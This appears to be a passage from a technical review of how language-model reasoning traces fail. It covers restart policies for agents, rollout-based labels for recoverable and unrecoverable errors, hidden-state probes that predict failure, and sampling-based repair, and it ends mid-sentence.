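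In replays of coding agents, the effect of restarting unfinished attempts depended heavily on when successful attempts tended to finish. Jain and Vedam took recorded attempts at seven software issues, with a total budget of 30 model calls, and calculated what would have happened if every attempt still unfinished after 16 calls had been restarted. GPT-5.6 Luna usually finished early, and its success rate rose from 82.9% to 85.1%. DeepSeek V4 Flash often succeeded later than call 16, and its rate fell from 68.6% to 26.3%. Luna's gain came from a single unfinished attempt and disappeared over a larger set of 19 issues, where restarting scored 68.2% and continuing scored 68.4%.

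Srinivasan and colleagues replayed restarts at 20,000 tokens, giving each new attempt only the tokens left under a shared limit. With a limit of 75,000 tokens, one Qwen3.5 agent solved 28.7% of tasks and used an average of 68,100 tokens when it always continued. When attempts with below-median predicted success were restarted, it solved 20.7% and used an average of 69,900 tokens. Across agents, token limits and thresholds, continuing solved more tasks with fewer tokens in 216 of 224 comparisons, and seven of the other eight were ties.

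Restart theory explains this result. The monitor could not distinguish good from bad attempts at the same task, so a flagged attempt had about the same chance of success as a new one. But the new attempt had to repeat the first 20,000 tokens of work, with less budget left to finish.

The theory fits language models less well in other respects. A search program stops when it finds a valid solution, but a model can finish with a wrong answer, so the operator needs some way to check answers before deciding whether to retry. The classical policies also restart until they succeed, so they could run indefinitely on a problem the model can't solve.

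Kautz and colleagues proposed, as future work, returning a search program to an intermediate state instead of restarting it from scratch. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does something similar for coding agents by letting the new attempt reuse edits from the stopped one. Reusing earlier work can help only if the failed attempt produced something worth keeping. Some problems are beyond the model from the start, some attempts become unrecoverable partway through, and others remain recoverable to the end.

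## Recoverable and unrecoverable errors

The continuation value V(t) of a prefix is the probability that a specified model, continuing from it within a specified budget, reaches a correct answer. The prefix is recoverable if V(t) is above a small set threshold. An operator who wants to repair a failed attempt needs to know which of its prefixes are recoverable. Checking each step for mistakes is not enough to identify them, because a model can recover from a wrong step or get stuck after a correct one.

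### Wrong steps and lost traces

A step is locally valid if it follows from what comes before it. A person or another model can judge this one step at a time. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, includes a prompt for GPT-o1 to identify the number of the first mistaken step in a failed solution, given the question and its correct answer.

In the failed tank attempt, the first error is in step 2. Two of the eight rollouts from step 2 succeeded, so the prefix was still recoverable at a threshold of 0.1. The division in step 3 is valid given the line above it, but none of the eight rollouts from there succeeded, so the attempt became unrecoverable at step 3.

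A model can be unable to finish a solution even when the prefix contains no errors. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) gave ten open models mathematics problems that they solved at most once in eight attempts, along with the first 20% to 80% of a stronger model's correct reasoning. On the problems that were hard for all ten, no model solved more than 9.2% of them. On each model's own set of hard problems, the highest solve rate was 35%.

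Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* that correct solutions can also contain wrong steps. Checking the final answer cannot detect these steps, and checking local validity would flag them even though they did not make the answer wrong.

### The best reachable value

Subhnil and colleagues define recoverability along a whole failed trace. They estimate V(t) from rollouts at each tested prefix. The best reachable value is the highest continuation value at the current step or any later one:

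V\*(t) = max V(t′) over all t′ ≥ t

V\*(t) can only stay level or fall as the trace goes on. A failed trace becomes unrecoverable at the first step where V\*(t) is 0.1 or less.

The table shows an invented trace of five steps, with its continuation values taken as known exactly.

| Trace up to | V(t) | V\*(t) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Step 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Step 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
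| Step 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Step 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The value drops to 0.20 at step 2 but returns to 0.40 after the model writes a better step, so the best reachable value at step 2 is 0.40. The best reachable value first falls to 0.1 or below at step 4 (the fifth value in the column), so the unrecoverable error is at step 4. A quicker way to find this step is to look for the last prefix with a value above 0.1, which here ends at step 3, and take the next step.

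Step 4 would remain the answer even if the value at step 2 had been 0.02. Recovery from such a low value is rare, because the current value equals the average of the values that could follow it. A prefix with a value of 0.02 can therefore lead to one with a value of 0.40 at most 5% of the time. An observer at step 2 could not have known that this trace would recover. The best reachable value is a label for completed traces, and a live monitor can at most predict it.

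Subhnil and colleagues use this value to sort failed traces into three types:

- In a capability gap, no tested prefix has a value above 0.1, including the bare problem.
- A PIT starts out above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below for good partway through. The step at which this happens is the PIT step.
- In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 at every tested prefix, including the last, and the model still gives a wrong answer.

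Near misses can exist only because Subhnil and colleagues also run fresh rollouts from the last prefix. If they had instead assigned that prefix a value of zero because the known answer was wrong, every near miss would have become a PIT.

They chose a threshold of 0.1 so that one success in 16 rollouts (a rate of 0.0625) does not make a prefix recoverable, although one in eight (0.125) does.

### Locating the error for training

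Researchers had already used rollouts to find the harmful step in a wrong solution when preparing training data, because training a model against the whole solution also discourages the correct steps in it.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (*Self-Explore*, 2024) had a model write four completions from each step of a wrong solution. They called the first step from which none succeeded the "first pit". They then trained the model to make that step less likely and a correct completion from just before it more likely. With this training, DeepSeek-Math reached 78.5% accuracy on GSM8K. Discouraging the later steps as well gave 75.9%, and discouraging whole wrong solutions gave 74.8%. They explain that the later steps may be sound reasoning from a bad premise, like the division in the tank example. They accept that a pit may be a correct step that the model cannot build on.

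Four completions often all fail even when the prefix still has a real chance of success. If that chance is 0.20, all four fail 41% of the time. On the invented trace above, the method would therefore place the first pit at step 2 in 38% of runs and at step 4 in 39%. Using more completions moves the pit later. For Mistral-7B on the MATH benchmark, the pit's average position went from step 1.86 with four completions to step 3.13 with 32.

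Using 32 completions instead of four did not produce a better model (17.1% accuracy versus 17.5%). Hwang and colleagues suggest that a step with a small chance of success may still be worth discouraging if better steps are available. That is reasonable for training, where a wrongly chosen step does little harm. An operator deciding whether to abandon an attempt has more reason to care whether its chance of success is 20% or zero.

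Setlur and colleagues choose the step with the lowest estimated value, and choose the first if several tie. In the invented trace, this is step 5. Subhnil and colleagues found that this rule and their own picked the same step in only 15.4% of PITs for a 4-billion-parameter model and 12.5% for an 8-billion-parameter model. With few rollouts per prefix, many estimates are zero, and the value often rises again after the first zero.

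Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, avoid running rollouts at every step by using a binary search:

1. Run several rollouts from the middle of the wrong solution.
2. If any of them succeeds, treat the first half as correct and search the second half.
3. If none succeeds, search the first half.
4. Repeat until one step is left.

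For a 64-step solution with eight rollouts at each point tested, this takes about 48 rollouts instead of 512. Luo and colleagues used it to produce more than 1.5 million step labels for training a model that grades reasoning.

The search works if every prefix before the error produces at least one success and every prefix after it produces none. In the invented trace, if the search starts at step 2 and all eight rollouts happen to fail, it moves to the first half and never tests step 4. Subhnil and colleagues replayed a more careful version on stored rollouts, first checking every second step and then bisecting. It came within two steps of the PIT step in 80.4% of cases. Because the same rollouts had defined the PIT steps, this figure measures how well the shortcut reproduces a full scan, and any errors in the scan carry over to the shortcut.

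### Dead ends in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, has a stricter definition of an unrecoverable state. *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019) defines a dead end as a state that leads to an undesired outcome whatever actions follow. The program can keep acting for a long time after entering one.

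In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to patients with sepsis. A dead end is a condition from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. They trained neural networks on hospital records to estimate the lowest probability of death that any future treatment could achieve. At a dead end this probability is 1. The opposite is a rescue state, from which some sequence of treatments is certain to succeed, although a doctor still has to find it.

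In symbols, where π is a policy (a rule for choosing what to do next) and V^π is the chance of success under it:

- dead end: V^π = 0 for every π
- unrecoverable prefix: V^π ≤ 0.1 for one particular π, the model in use

The best reachable value does not close this gap, because it takes the maximum over the later steps of one trace, not over policies.

By the stricter definition, written reasoning has almost no dead ends. However bad a prefix is, some policy could reject the work so far and write a correct solution, provided enough tokens remain. A prefix is unrecoverable in practice only because the model in use rarely does this. Agents can reach true dead ends because some of their actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, are irreversible.

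### Errors from too few rollouts

Rollout labels are least reliable near the threshold. If a prefix has a true 20% chance of success, eight rollouts from it will all fail 17% of the time. The table gives the probability that a prefix appears unrecoverable, meaning that its estimated chance of success is 10% or less.

| True value | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81% | 66% | 81% |
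| 0.20 | 41% | 17% | 14% |
| 0.40 | 13% | 2% | 0.3% |

Going from eight rollouts to 16 hardly helps identify a prefix with a 0.20 chance of success as recoverable, because one success is no longer enough. The extra rollouts mostly help avoid mistaking unrecoverable prefixes for recoverable ones. A prefix with a 0.05 chance of success, which is below the threshold, wrongly appears recoverable 34% of the time with eight rollouts and 19% with 16.

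In the data of Subhnil and colleagues, one rollout in each set always chose the most probable token, and the others were sampled randomly. Suppose random sampling from a prefix succeeds 20% of the time. In a set of eight, if the first kind of rollout fails, the seven random ones will also all fail 21% of the time, making the prefix appear unrecoverable.

Errors also build up along a trace because the best reachable value is the highest of many estimates. If ten consecutive prefixes each have a true value of 0.05 and each gets eight rollouts, there is a 98% chance that at least one prefix will show a success. Everything before that prefix then counts as recoverable, which moves the PIT step later or turns the trace into a near miss. *MM-PRM* (2025), on training models to grade reasoning about images and text, also describes rollout labels as unstable, especially for long chains of reasoning.

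Most labelling systems also waste rollouts by giving every prefix the same number, as *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) argues. A prefix with seven successes in eight rollouts is clearly recoverable, while one with a single success would benefit from more. Subhnil and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating about a sixth of the prefixes with 16 rollouts instead of eight. Nearly three-quarters of the PIT steps are based on 16 rollouts.

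They also labelled some of the 4-billion-parameter model's traces twice. The earlier set of labels used four rollouts per prefix, or eight for repeated prefixes. Of the traces labelled as PITs in that set, 815 are also in the larger set. In the larger set, 76 of these are labelled as capability gaps and eight as near misses, so 84 (10%) changed type.

The direction of the change is consistent with sampling noise. One lucky success in four rollouts gives a rate of 0.25, which is enough to make a nearly hopeless trace look recoverable, and more rollouts tend to lower that estimate. The 10% figure probably understates the label noise, because it leaves out traces that the smaller set had classed as capability gaps or near misses and doesn't count PITs that kept their type but moved to a different step.

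### How common each type is

Subhnil and colleagues had two versions of Qwen3 attempt 35,854 hard mathematics problems, nearly always four times each. The 4-billion-parameter version failed in 20% of its attempts and the 8-billion version in 17%. The table breaks down these failures.

| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Failed traces | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 55.6% | 53.2% |
| PITs | 39.2% | 38.2% |
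| Near misses | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| Median position of the PIT step | 70% of the way through | 75% of the way through |

In more than half of the failures, then, the trace contained no point worth resuming from for the model that wrote it. Most of the other traces became unrecoverable at some point. In half of these, the PIT step came after the model had written at least 70% of the trace, so even a monitor that recognized the step perfectly would often save less than a third of the trace. The measured PIT step may be later than the true one, because lucky rollouts late in a trace shift the measurement later.

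The best reachable value was also usually low already just before a PIT step, although in some traces it was still above 0.25. Many traces with a PIT step seem to have lost their chance of success gradually, and the step marks where the remaining chance fell below an arbitrary threshold.

The shares change by less than two percentage points when the threshold varies between 0.05 and 0.10. Much of this stability comes from the method, because eight rollouts can't produce a success rate between zero and 0.125. At a threshold of 0.15, one success in eight no longer counts as recoverable, so some PITs become capability gaps.

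A grading error can also look like a capability gap, because a grader that rejects a correct answer for its form is likely to reject that answer in every rollout. Subhnil and colleagues found correct answers marked wrong because the model had written "true" where the reference said "yes". Correcting such cases moved the shares by at most 0.6 points. The grader couldn't parse the answers in a further 2,853 of the smaller model's capability gaps and PITs, about a tenth of that model's failures.

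### What changes the answer

A rollout counts as a success if its final answer is correct, even when the argument for it is invalid. Hwang and colleagues consider this safe when the answer is a number, since few wrong arguments produce the right number, but not for true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. Guessing on a yes-or-no question gives the right answer half the time, far above the threshold of 0.1, so a model's failures would count as near misses even if it were only guessing.

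This is a concern for the Qwen3 data, where problems with a yes-or-no or single-letter answer produced 47% of the smaller model's failures. A capability gap on such a question means the model gives the wrong answer almost every time. Unlike on a numerical problem, the model must then be confidently mistaken, unless the reference answer or the grading is wrong. An operator who needs a sound argument as well as a correct answer would have to check the reasoning of each successful rollout, and fewer prefixes would count as recoverable.

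A longer budget can turn an unrecoverable prefix into a recoverable one. The Qwen3 models had about 16,000 tokens for each original attempt, but each rollout stopped after 4,096. A problem that takes 8,000 tokens to solve would therefore never be solved in a rollout from the bare problem. Rollouts from later prefixes of a failed trace have less work left, but those prefixes may already contain the error. Such a trace would count as a capability gap even if the model could solve the problem on a full-length retry. The true share of problems beyond these models could thus be well below 53% to 56%, and measuring the difference would require longer rollouts. In the earlier Ministral-3 results, a token limit strongly affected success from a fresh start.

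Allowing more attempts has a similar effect. Setlur and colleagues define a step's value by the number of steps still allowed and the policy that takes them. In most of their experiments, that policy keeps the best of five completions. For the invented trace, the chance that at least one of five completions from step 4 succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. By this best-of-five standard, the trace is still recoverable at step 4 and becomes unrecoverable at step 5. However, the operator must be able to tell which of the five answers is right, which is possible when preparing training data with known answers but often not in live use.

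Passing the trace to a stronger model may not help, because models that score higher on benchmarks are not always better at recovering from a distraction. Li and Goyal tested this recovery in 15 models. They took a model's own reasoning on a problem that all 15 solved every time, inserted a passage of its reasoning about a different problem, and let it continue. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on the mathematics benchmarks (82.6%) but recovered only 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered 98.4% of the time.

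The inserted passages were unrelated to the problem, so they differ from most real mistakes, and each model continued from its own text rather than another model's failed trace. Still, the experiment shows that a model's skill at solving problems from scratch is a poor predictor of its skill at continuing from a bad prefix. A stronger model may do better by restarting from the original problem. Testing whether it can recover from a particular failed trace requires rollouts from that model.

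Training can also change which errors a model recovers from. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that trains a model, given a correct start followed by a wrong step, to prefer a continuation that corrects the step over one that builds on it. If the training works, prefixes that were unrecoverable become recoverable, and labels made with the old model are out of date.

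A new tool has the same kind of effect. If a model fails because of repeated arithmetic errors, access to a calculator could raise the value of every prefix with the right equations, without changing the text. The state of existing tools also matters, since a broken search tool may start working again, as it did in some of the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Whether an error is unrecoverable therefore depends on the model and its sampling settings, the tokens and attempts it has left, its tools, the grader and the threshold. In the Qwen3 study, a prefix counts as unrecoverable if the same model, given at most 4,096 more tokens, reached an accepted answer in none of eight continuations, or in at most one of 16, from that prefix and from every later one tested. An operator who plans to allow 16,000 tokens, or to hand the trace to another model, needs rollouts made under those conditions before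 abandoning the attempt.

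## Reading recoverability from hidden states

If the hidden states showed whether a failed attempt was recoverable, a probe could detect this with far less compute than rollouts. Subhnil and colleagues tested this on the two Qwen3 models (4B and 8B) whose failures they had labeled with rollouts. They trained probes to distinguish capability gaps, PITs and near misses, and to find the PIT step.

### The data and the baselines

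Each model produced 144,000 traces, including the correct ones. For each step of a trace, the main probes take the hidden states of layers 23 and 24 at one token. Subhnil and colleagues chose these layers without looking at the failure types or PIT steps, because probes there predicted the final label best.

Besides length and difficulty, a probe can detect the format of a task. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that seemed to identify the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed information about the question's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

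Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with baselines that use no hidden states. Before evaluating the probes, they decided to count one as using hidden-state information only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 higher than the strongest baseline's and the difference was statistically clear.

### Which failures the confidence probe misses

The confidence probe is a small transformer trained on whether final answers were correct. At each step, it takes the hidden states so far and outputs the probability of a correct final answer, so a low output is a warning of failure. Its AUROC on completed traces was 0.81, only slightly higher than that of a simple text classifier.

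The probe's advantage of about 0.035 was statistically clear but smaller than the required 0.05. Adding its output to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe provides information that those features lack.

The probe was also well calibrated, with an average gap of 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points between predicted and actual success rates. But it greatly overestimated failed traces' chances of being correct. The table shows how often it gave them at least a 50% chance, even at the last step.

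| Failure type | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| PIT | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Good overall calibration is possible despite these misses because at least 80% of all traces were correct.

The order of the failure types matters more than the percentages, which depend on the 50% cutoff. For the 8B model, when a random PIT was compared with a random near miss, the probe rated the PIT more likely to be correct 76% of the time. An exact estimate of the continuation value would never rank the PIT higher at the last step, where a near miss has a value above 0.1 and a PIT does not. The probe's output is therefore a poor estimate of the continuation value on failed traces, even though training on final labels should in principle lead to that value.

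The probe may miss PITs more often than near misses because many PITs have settled on a wrong answer, and their hidden states resemble those of traces that have settled on a right one. A near miss could still end in several different answers. Subhnil and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they checked whether other differences between the traces explain the gap. After they controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start, the probe still missed PITs more often, by 12.5 percentage points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. Only the 8B result exceeded the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

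The 4B result shows why the probe has to be tested on problems it was not trained on. When traces of the same problem could appear in both the training and test data, the difference rose from 3.7 to 8.5 points, which would have passed.

Whether a probe scores PITs above near misses also depends on how it is trained. The combined probe uses the same hidden states, but for failed traces it learns to predict the fraction of successful rollouts from each prefix. For the 8B model, it gave a random PIT a higher score than a random near miss only 40% of the time. For the 4B model, it did so 36% of the time, compared with 67% for the confidence probe.

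The change in labels may not be the only cause of this reversal, because the combined probe also uses later steps to score earlier ones, weights the steps differently and follows a different training schedule. Subhnil and colleagues think the labels produce the new order, because near misses are separated from PITs by their rollout rates at the last prefix. An operator therefore can't assume that a failed trace with a higher score from a correctness probe is more likely to be recoverable.

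### Early warning without a diagnosis

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger signal for wrong answers. On 200 held-out problems, a linear probe on the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-3B's trace had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.67 for the model's stated confidence. On the four other models tested on held-out problems, the probe reached 0.72 to 0.85.

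For Qwen2.5-3B, the hidden state after the first step alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words in that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own errors internally while their output expresses confidence in them.

But this early signal could also reflect the difficulty of the problem, and the words of one step are a weak control for that.

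Choosing between attempts at the same problem is a better test. Yuan and colleagues took 12 attempts at each problem from Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the best probe score. It was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random attempt and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of the problems. For the 7B model, the probe's choice did slightly worse than a random one (70% versus 72%).

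The probe's scores carried some information about individual attempts. In four models, wrong attempts scored worse on average than correct attempts at the same problem, although in one the difference was only 0.13 standard deviations. In a DeepSeek reasoning model, wrong attempts scored better on average, but the difference was not statistically clear.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to use the signal to correct the reasoning. Shifting the hidden states away from the direction associated with errors changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points. Replacing or blending hidden states with those from a correct attempt never improved accuracy, and an equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero. They describe the probe as a way to detect errors, not correct them. The probe predicts only the final label, so it cannot identify the type of failure or the step responsible.

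### Separating capability gaps from PITs

The confidence probe misses capability gaps and PITs about equally often, so its output is little help in telling them apart. Subhnil and colleagues used transcoders to train another classifier for this. A transcoder is a separate network that approximates one component of a layer using a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

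For each problem, the classifier takes the transcoder features from layers 19 to 24, summed over one finished failed trace. It predicts the problem's rollout-based label, either capability gap or PIT. The table shows the classifier's AUROC.

| Input | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 0.667 | 0.721 |
| Strongest baseline without hidden states | 0.618 | 0.666 |
| Hidden states from the same layers | 0.580 | 0.646 |

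The advantage over the baseline was 0.055 for the 8B model, just above the required 0.05, and 0.049 for the 4B model, just below it. This difference means little, since reordering the rows of the data moved a baseline's AUROC by about 0.01.

The hidden states themselves did worse than the baseline. The transcoders turn them into 40 to 64 times as many numbers, which may make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. Subhnil and colleagues did not test whether a random expansion of the same size would help as much.

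Excluding problems with doubtful labels, such as those where the grader had rejected a correct answer, increased the classifier's advantage over the baselines to 0.065 and 0.083. The classifier's AUROC fell slightly, but the baselines' fell further, possibly because the question text had helped them predict which kinds of problem the grader would get wrong.

Even with an AUROC of 0.72, the classifier orders more than a quarter of the pairs incorrectly. It also needs a finished trace that the operator already knows is wrong, so it might help decide whether to retry a problem but can't save tokens on the first attempt.

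### Finding the PIT step

PIT steps tend to come late, so guessing a late step is often nearly right. The length rule does this using only the number of steps L:

predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))

Subhnil and colleagues choose the fraction f that works best on problems outside the test set. For example, if f is 0.75 and a trace has 13 steps, the rule predicts step 9. A prediction counts as a hit if it is within two steps of the PIT step, so this one is a hit if the PIT step is anywhere from 7 to 11.

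The pointer probe takes the hidden states of a completed trace and estimates the probability that each step is the PIT step. Subhnil and colleagues trained it directly on PIT steps found with rollouts. The value probe learns to predict rollout success rates, using only PITs and near misses, and then applies the definition of the PIT step to its predictions. The table shows the average share of hits.

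| Probe and test | Probe | Length rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer probe, 4B, main labels | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Pointer probe, 4B, labels from fewer rollouts | 42.9% | 44.6% |
| Value probe, 4B, labels from fewer rollouts | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Value probe, 8B, main labels | 42.9% | 50.3% |

On the main labels, the pointer probe did not beat the length rule in any of ten training runs. In each run, one method was right and the other wrong on about a third of the traces, with neither clearly ahead. Averaging the predictions of five pointer probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points in one training setup. In the other, the gain was 1.7 points, which was not statistically clear.

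The value probe was better at identifying the type of failure. Its prediction at the last tested prefix separated near misses from PITs with an AUROC of 0.91 for both models. However, the operator would first have to know that the trace had failed and that the failure was not a capability gap. The comparison also had no baseline without hidden states.

The value probe's estimates at individual steps were less accurate than always predicting zero. For the 4B model, the probe's average absolute error was 0.123, compared with 0.104 for predicting zero. This comparison puts the probe at a disadvantage, because training pushes it towards the average success rate, while predicting the median minimises average absolute error. If 60% of similar prefixes have a success rate of 0 and 40% have a rate of 0.3, predicting the correct average of 0.12 gives an error of 0.144, but predicting zero gives 0.12.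 The probe's failure to locate the PIT step is stronger evidence against it.

The rollout search's score of 80.4% is not comparable with these figures, because the search reused the rollouts that had defined the PIT steps. The labels depend partly on chance in those rollouts, which a probe can't observe. With fresh rollouts, the search would probably agree with the labels less often. The search tested an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace. At four continuations per prefix, that would take at least 26 continuations of up to 4,096 tokens each.

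### Other targets in the hidden states

Alvarez and Baheri (*Where Does Reasoning Break?*, 2026) look for the first locally wrong step, which can differ from the PIT step. They propose that hidden states change in a regular way during correct reasoning and depart suddenly from that pattern at the first error.

The "teacher" detector measures each step relative to the average hidden state of the steps labeled correct in the same trace. It found the first error in 68.7% of traces on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labeled errors. The "student" detector learns to imitate the teacher and needs no labels for new traces. It reached 34.4%, below the 46.3% achieved by a simple measure of token entropy.

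The teacher's result is weak evidence that the hidden states contain information about the error, because the teacher's measurements depend partly on the labels. Suppose a trace has four correct steps and every hidden state is pure noise. The average squared distance from the mean of the correct steps is then 0.75 times the noise variance for a correct step and 1.25 times for a wrong step, which isn't included in the mean. The teacher could therefore do better than chance even if the hidden states contained no information about errors. Alvarez and Baheri accept that the teacher can't be used in practice and treat it as an upper bound.

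The student did much better on some other datasets, including 92.9% on PRM800K, another set of labeled mathematical solutions. But it needs the finished trace, and when trained on one model and tested on another, it found only 27% to 35% of first errors, compared with 74% to 76% on the original model.

Probes can also detect when a model settles on an answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after each sentence, forced an answer and recorded the model's confidence in it. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence with the largest rise in confidence. The answer usually stayed the same after that sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, a probe that used only the text so far typically detected the boundary one sentence after it occurred.

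This target is easier to label than a PIT step, because a single forced answer shows what the model would say at that point, whereas finding a PIT step takes many continuations. Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning greatly increased the model's confidence in the correct answer, which excludes most failures. Even on a failed trace, a model that has settled on a wrong answer might still recover by rejecting that answer later.

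### What a prefix can determine

The PIT step depends on what happens later in the trace, so a prefix may not contain enough information to identify it. Suppose two prefixes each have a continuation value of 0.3. After the first, the value stays at 0.3 until the model samples its final answer, so the best reachable value is 0.3. After the second, the next step either raises the value to 0.6 or lowers it to zero for good, with equal probability. If the value never goes above 0.6, the best reachable value for the second prefix is 0.6 after a rise and 0.3 after a drop, and no probe on the prefix could predict which will occur.

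Subhnil and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among failed traces, a function of the prefix can return the exact best reachable value only if that value has no variance once the prefix is known:

Var(V\*(t) | prefix up to step t) = 0

A prefix likewise determines the PIT step only if every failed trace that continues from it has the same PIT step. Better labels or a larger probe can't remove this limit, although a probe could still estimate the average or most likely step.

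They do not use the proof to explain why their probes failed. They never measured the variance, which can be zero even when the continuation value is strictly between zero and one, as the first prefix in the example shows. The pointer probe also had the completed trace, whose continuation values fully determine its PIT step, so the limit on prefixes does not apply to it.

### Missing information, noisy labels or wrong positions

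The hidden states may lack the information needed to find the PIT step, though the gain from averaging five pointer probes suggests that they contain at least a little information beyond trace length. The main probes also covered only two layers, which Subhnil and colleagues had chosen for predicting the final answer. Other layers might be better for finding where the chance of recovery is lost. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found that states from failed arithmetic traces could still produce the correct answer when transferred to another run. Failed traces can therefore contain useful information that the written answer does not show, but this is not evidence about the PIT step.

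Subhnil and colleagues think noisy labels are the more important problem. Their labels agreed with labels based on more rollouts 75% of the time with 16 rollouts per prefix and 64% with eight. Nobody knows how high a perfect probe could score against such labels.

Noise also lowers the length rule's score, so it does not necessarily explain why the probes failed to beat the rule. But noise may favour the rule, because lucky rollouts move the labeled PIT step later, especially in long traces.

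More rollouts per prefix might not be enough for accurate probes. *The Point of No Return* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2026) used 50 rollouts per prefix to find where models commit to deception, but its probes on raw hidden states had AUROCs of only 0.65 to 0.71 in unfamiliar settings.

The third explanation is a mistake in collecting the hidden states. Subhnil and colleagues processed traces in batches and added padding at the front of the shorter ones, but did not adjust the recorded token positions to match. The hidden states therefore came from positions up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the traces, the state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier step. Subhnil and colleagues did not repeat any experiment with the correct positions.

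This mistake alone probably did not cause the negative result. Steps contain at least 400 tokens, so an error of 512 tokens normally reaches back no further than the previous step, and the scoring allows an error of two steps. The pointer probe also had the states from the following steps. But the size of the error varied between traces, which could have made a weak signal harder to learn.

### Using the results in a live monitor

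A low output from the confidence probe is evidence that the answer will be wrong. A high output does not rule out a PIT, since the 8B probe gave 81% of PITs at least a 50% chance of being correct. These miss rates come from the last step, which is too late for stopping to shorten the reasoning. The study does not report miss rates by failure type earlier in the trace, so a monitor at the halfway point might miss different proportions.

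Predictions in the middle of a trace were less accurate overall. Probes on the same two layers had an AUROC of about 0.72 there when the researchers compared traces of similar difficulty, and that control may account for part of the drop from 0.81.

Watching for a sudden fall in confidence would not reveal the PIT step either. For the 8B model, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 3.5 percentage points lower at the PIT step than at other steps, but only 0.5 points lower than at steps in a similar position. For the 4B model, the difference from steps in a similar position was not statistically clear.

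The miss rates also imply that the 8B probe catches a disproportionate number of near misses. They make up about 9% of its failed traces, but about 21% of those scoring below 50% at the last step. Capability gaps make up another 48%, and PITs the rest. An operator who gave up on every trace scoring below 50% would abandon near misses at nearly three times the rate of PITs.

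## Retry and repair: which failures each can fix

An operator who can't identify the type of failure from hidden states can still make a second attempt and see whether it works. Second attempts differ in what they keep from the first.

| Second attempt | What it keeps | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Only the problem | The random draws |
| Restart with saved work | The problem and a product of the first attempt, such as code edits | All of the reasoning, and whether to use the saved work |
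| Repair from a checked prefix | The trace up to a step that a checker accepted | Everything after that step |
| Altered sampling | The problem, and sometimes a prefix | The probabilities from which the model draws its tokens |

Repeated retries should eventually solve a PIT or a near miss, since both start out recoverable. Retries and repairs rarely help with a capability gap because they don't change the model. Altered sampling in effect changes the model, because it draws tokens from different probabilities.

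### Displacing the preferred token

A language model gives each candidate token a score z, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities proportional to exp(z/T), where the temperature T controls how evenly the probability is spread. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z₁ − z₂)/T). Raising T moves this ratio towards 1 but never past it, so the token with the highest logit stays the most probable at every temperature. Neither changing the temperature nor retrying changes the logits at a given prefix.

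Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026), in *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, compare this with mixing in the predictions of an earlier checkpoint, which is the same model before its training on reasoning:

z(mixed) = α × z(current) + (1 − α) × z(earlier)

Suppose that on the tank problem, the current model's logit for the mistaken plus sign is 1 higher than its logit for the minus sign. In the earlier checkpoint, the minus sign's logit is 3 higher. With α = 0.7, the minus sign leads by 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.2. If these are the only two candidates, the probabilities are as follows.

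| Sampling | Plus sign | Minus sign |
|---|---|---|
| Retry at T = 0.6 | 84% | 16% |
| Higher temperature, T = 1.5 | 66% | 34% |
| Mixed logits, T = 1 | 45% | 55% |

If the current model scores the wrong token higher by a and the earlier model scores the right token higher by b, mixing them puts the right token first whenever α is below b/(a + b), which is 0.75 here. If both models score the wrong token higher, no mixture puts the right token first.

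Retries can succeed even when a wrong token remains the most likely. With the minus sign at 16% per attempt, ten retries have an 82% chance of drawing it at least once. If its probability were 0.1%, that chance would be 1%. Mixing should therefore matter most for mistakes that the model makes with high confidence, which may include committed failures.

### Three features of a failed trace

Islah and colleagues look for signs of which intervention a failed problem needs. For each token in a failed trace, they measure how much more the current model favours that token than the earlier checkpoint does, beyond what is normal at that position. From this excess they compute three features and average each over the problem's failed attempts:

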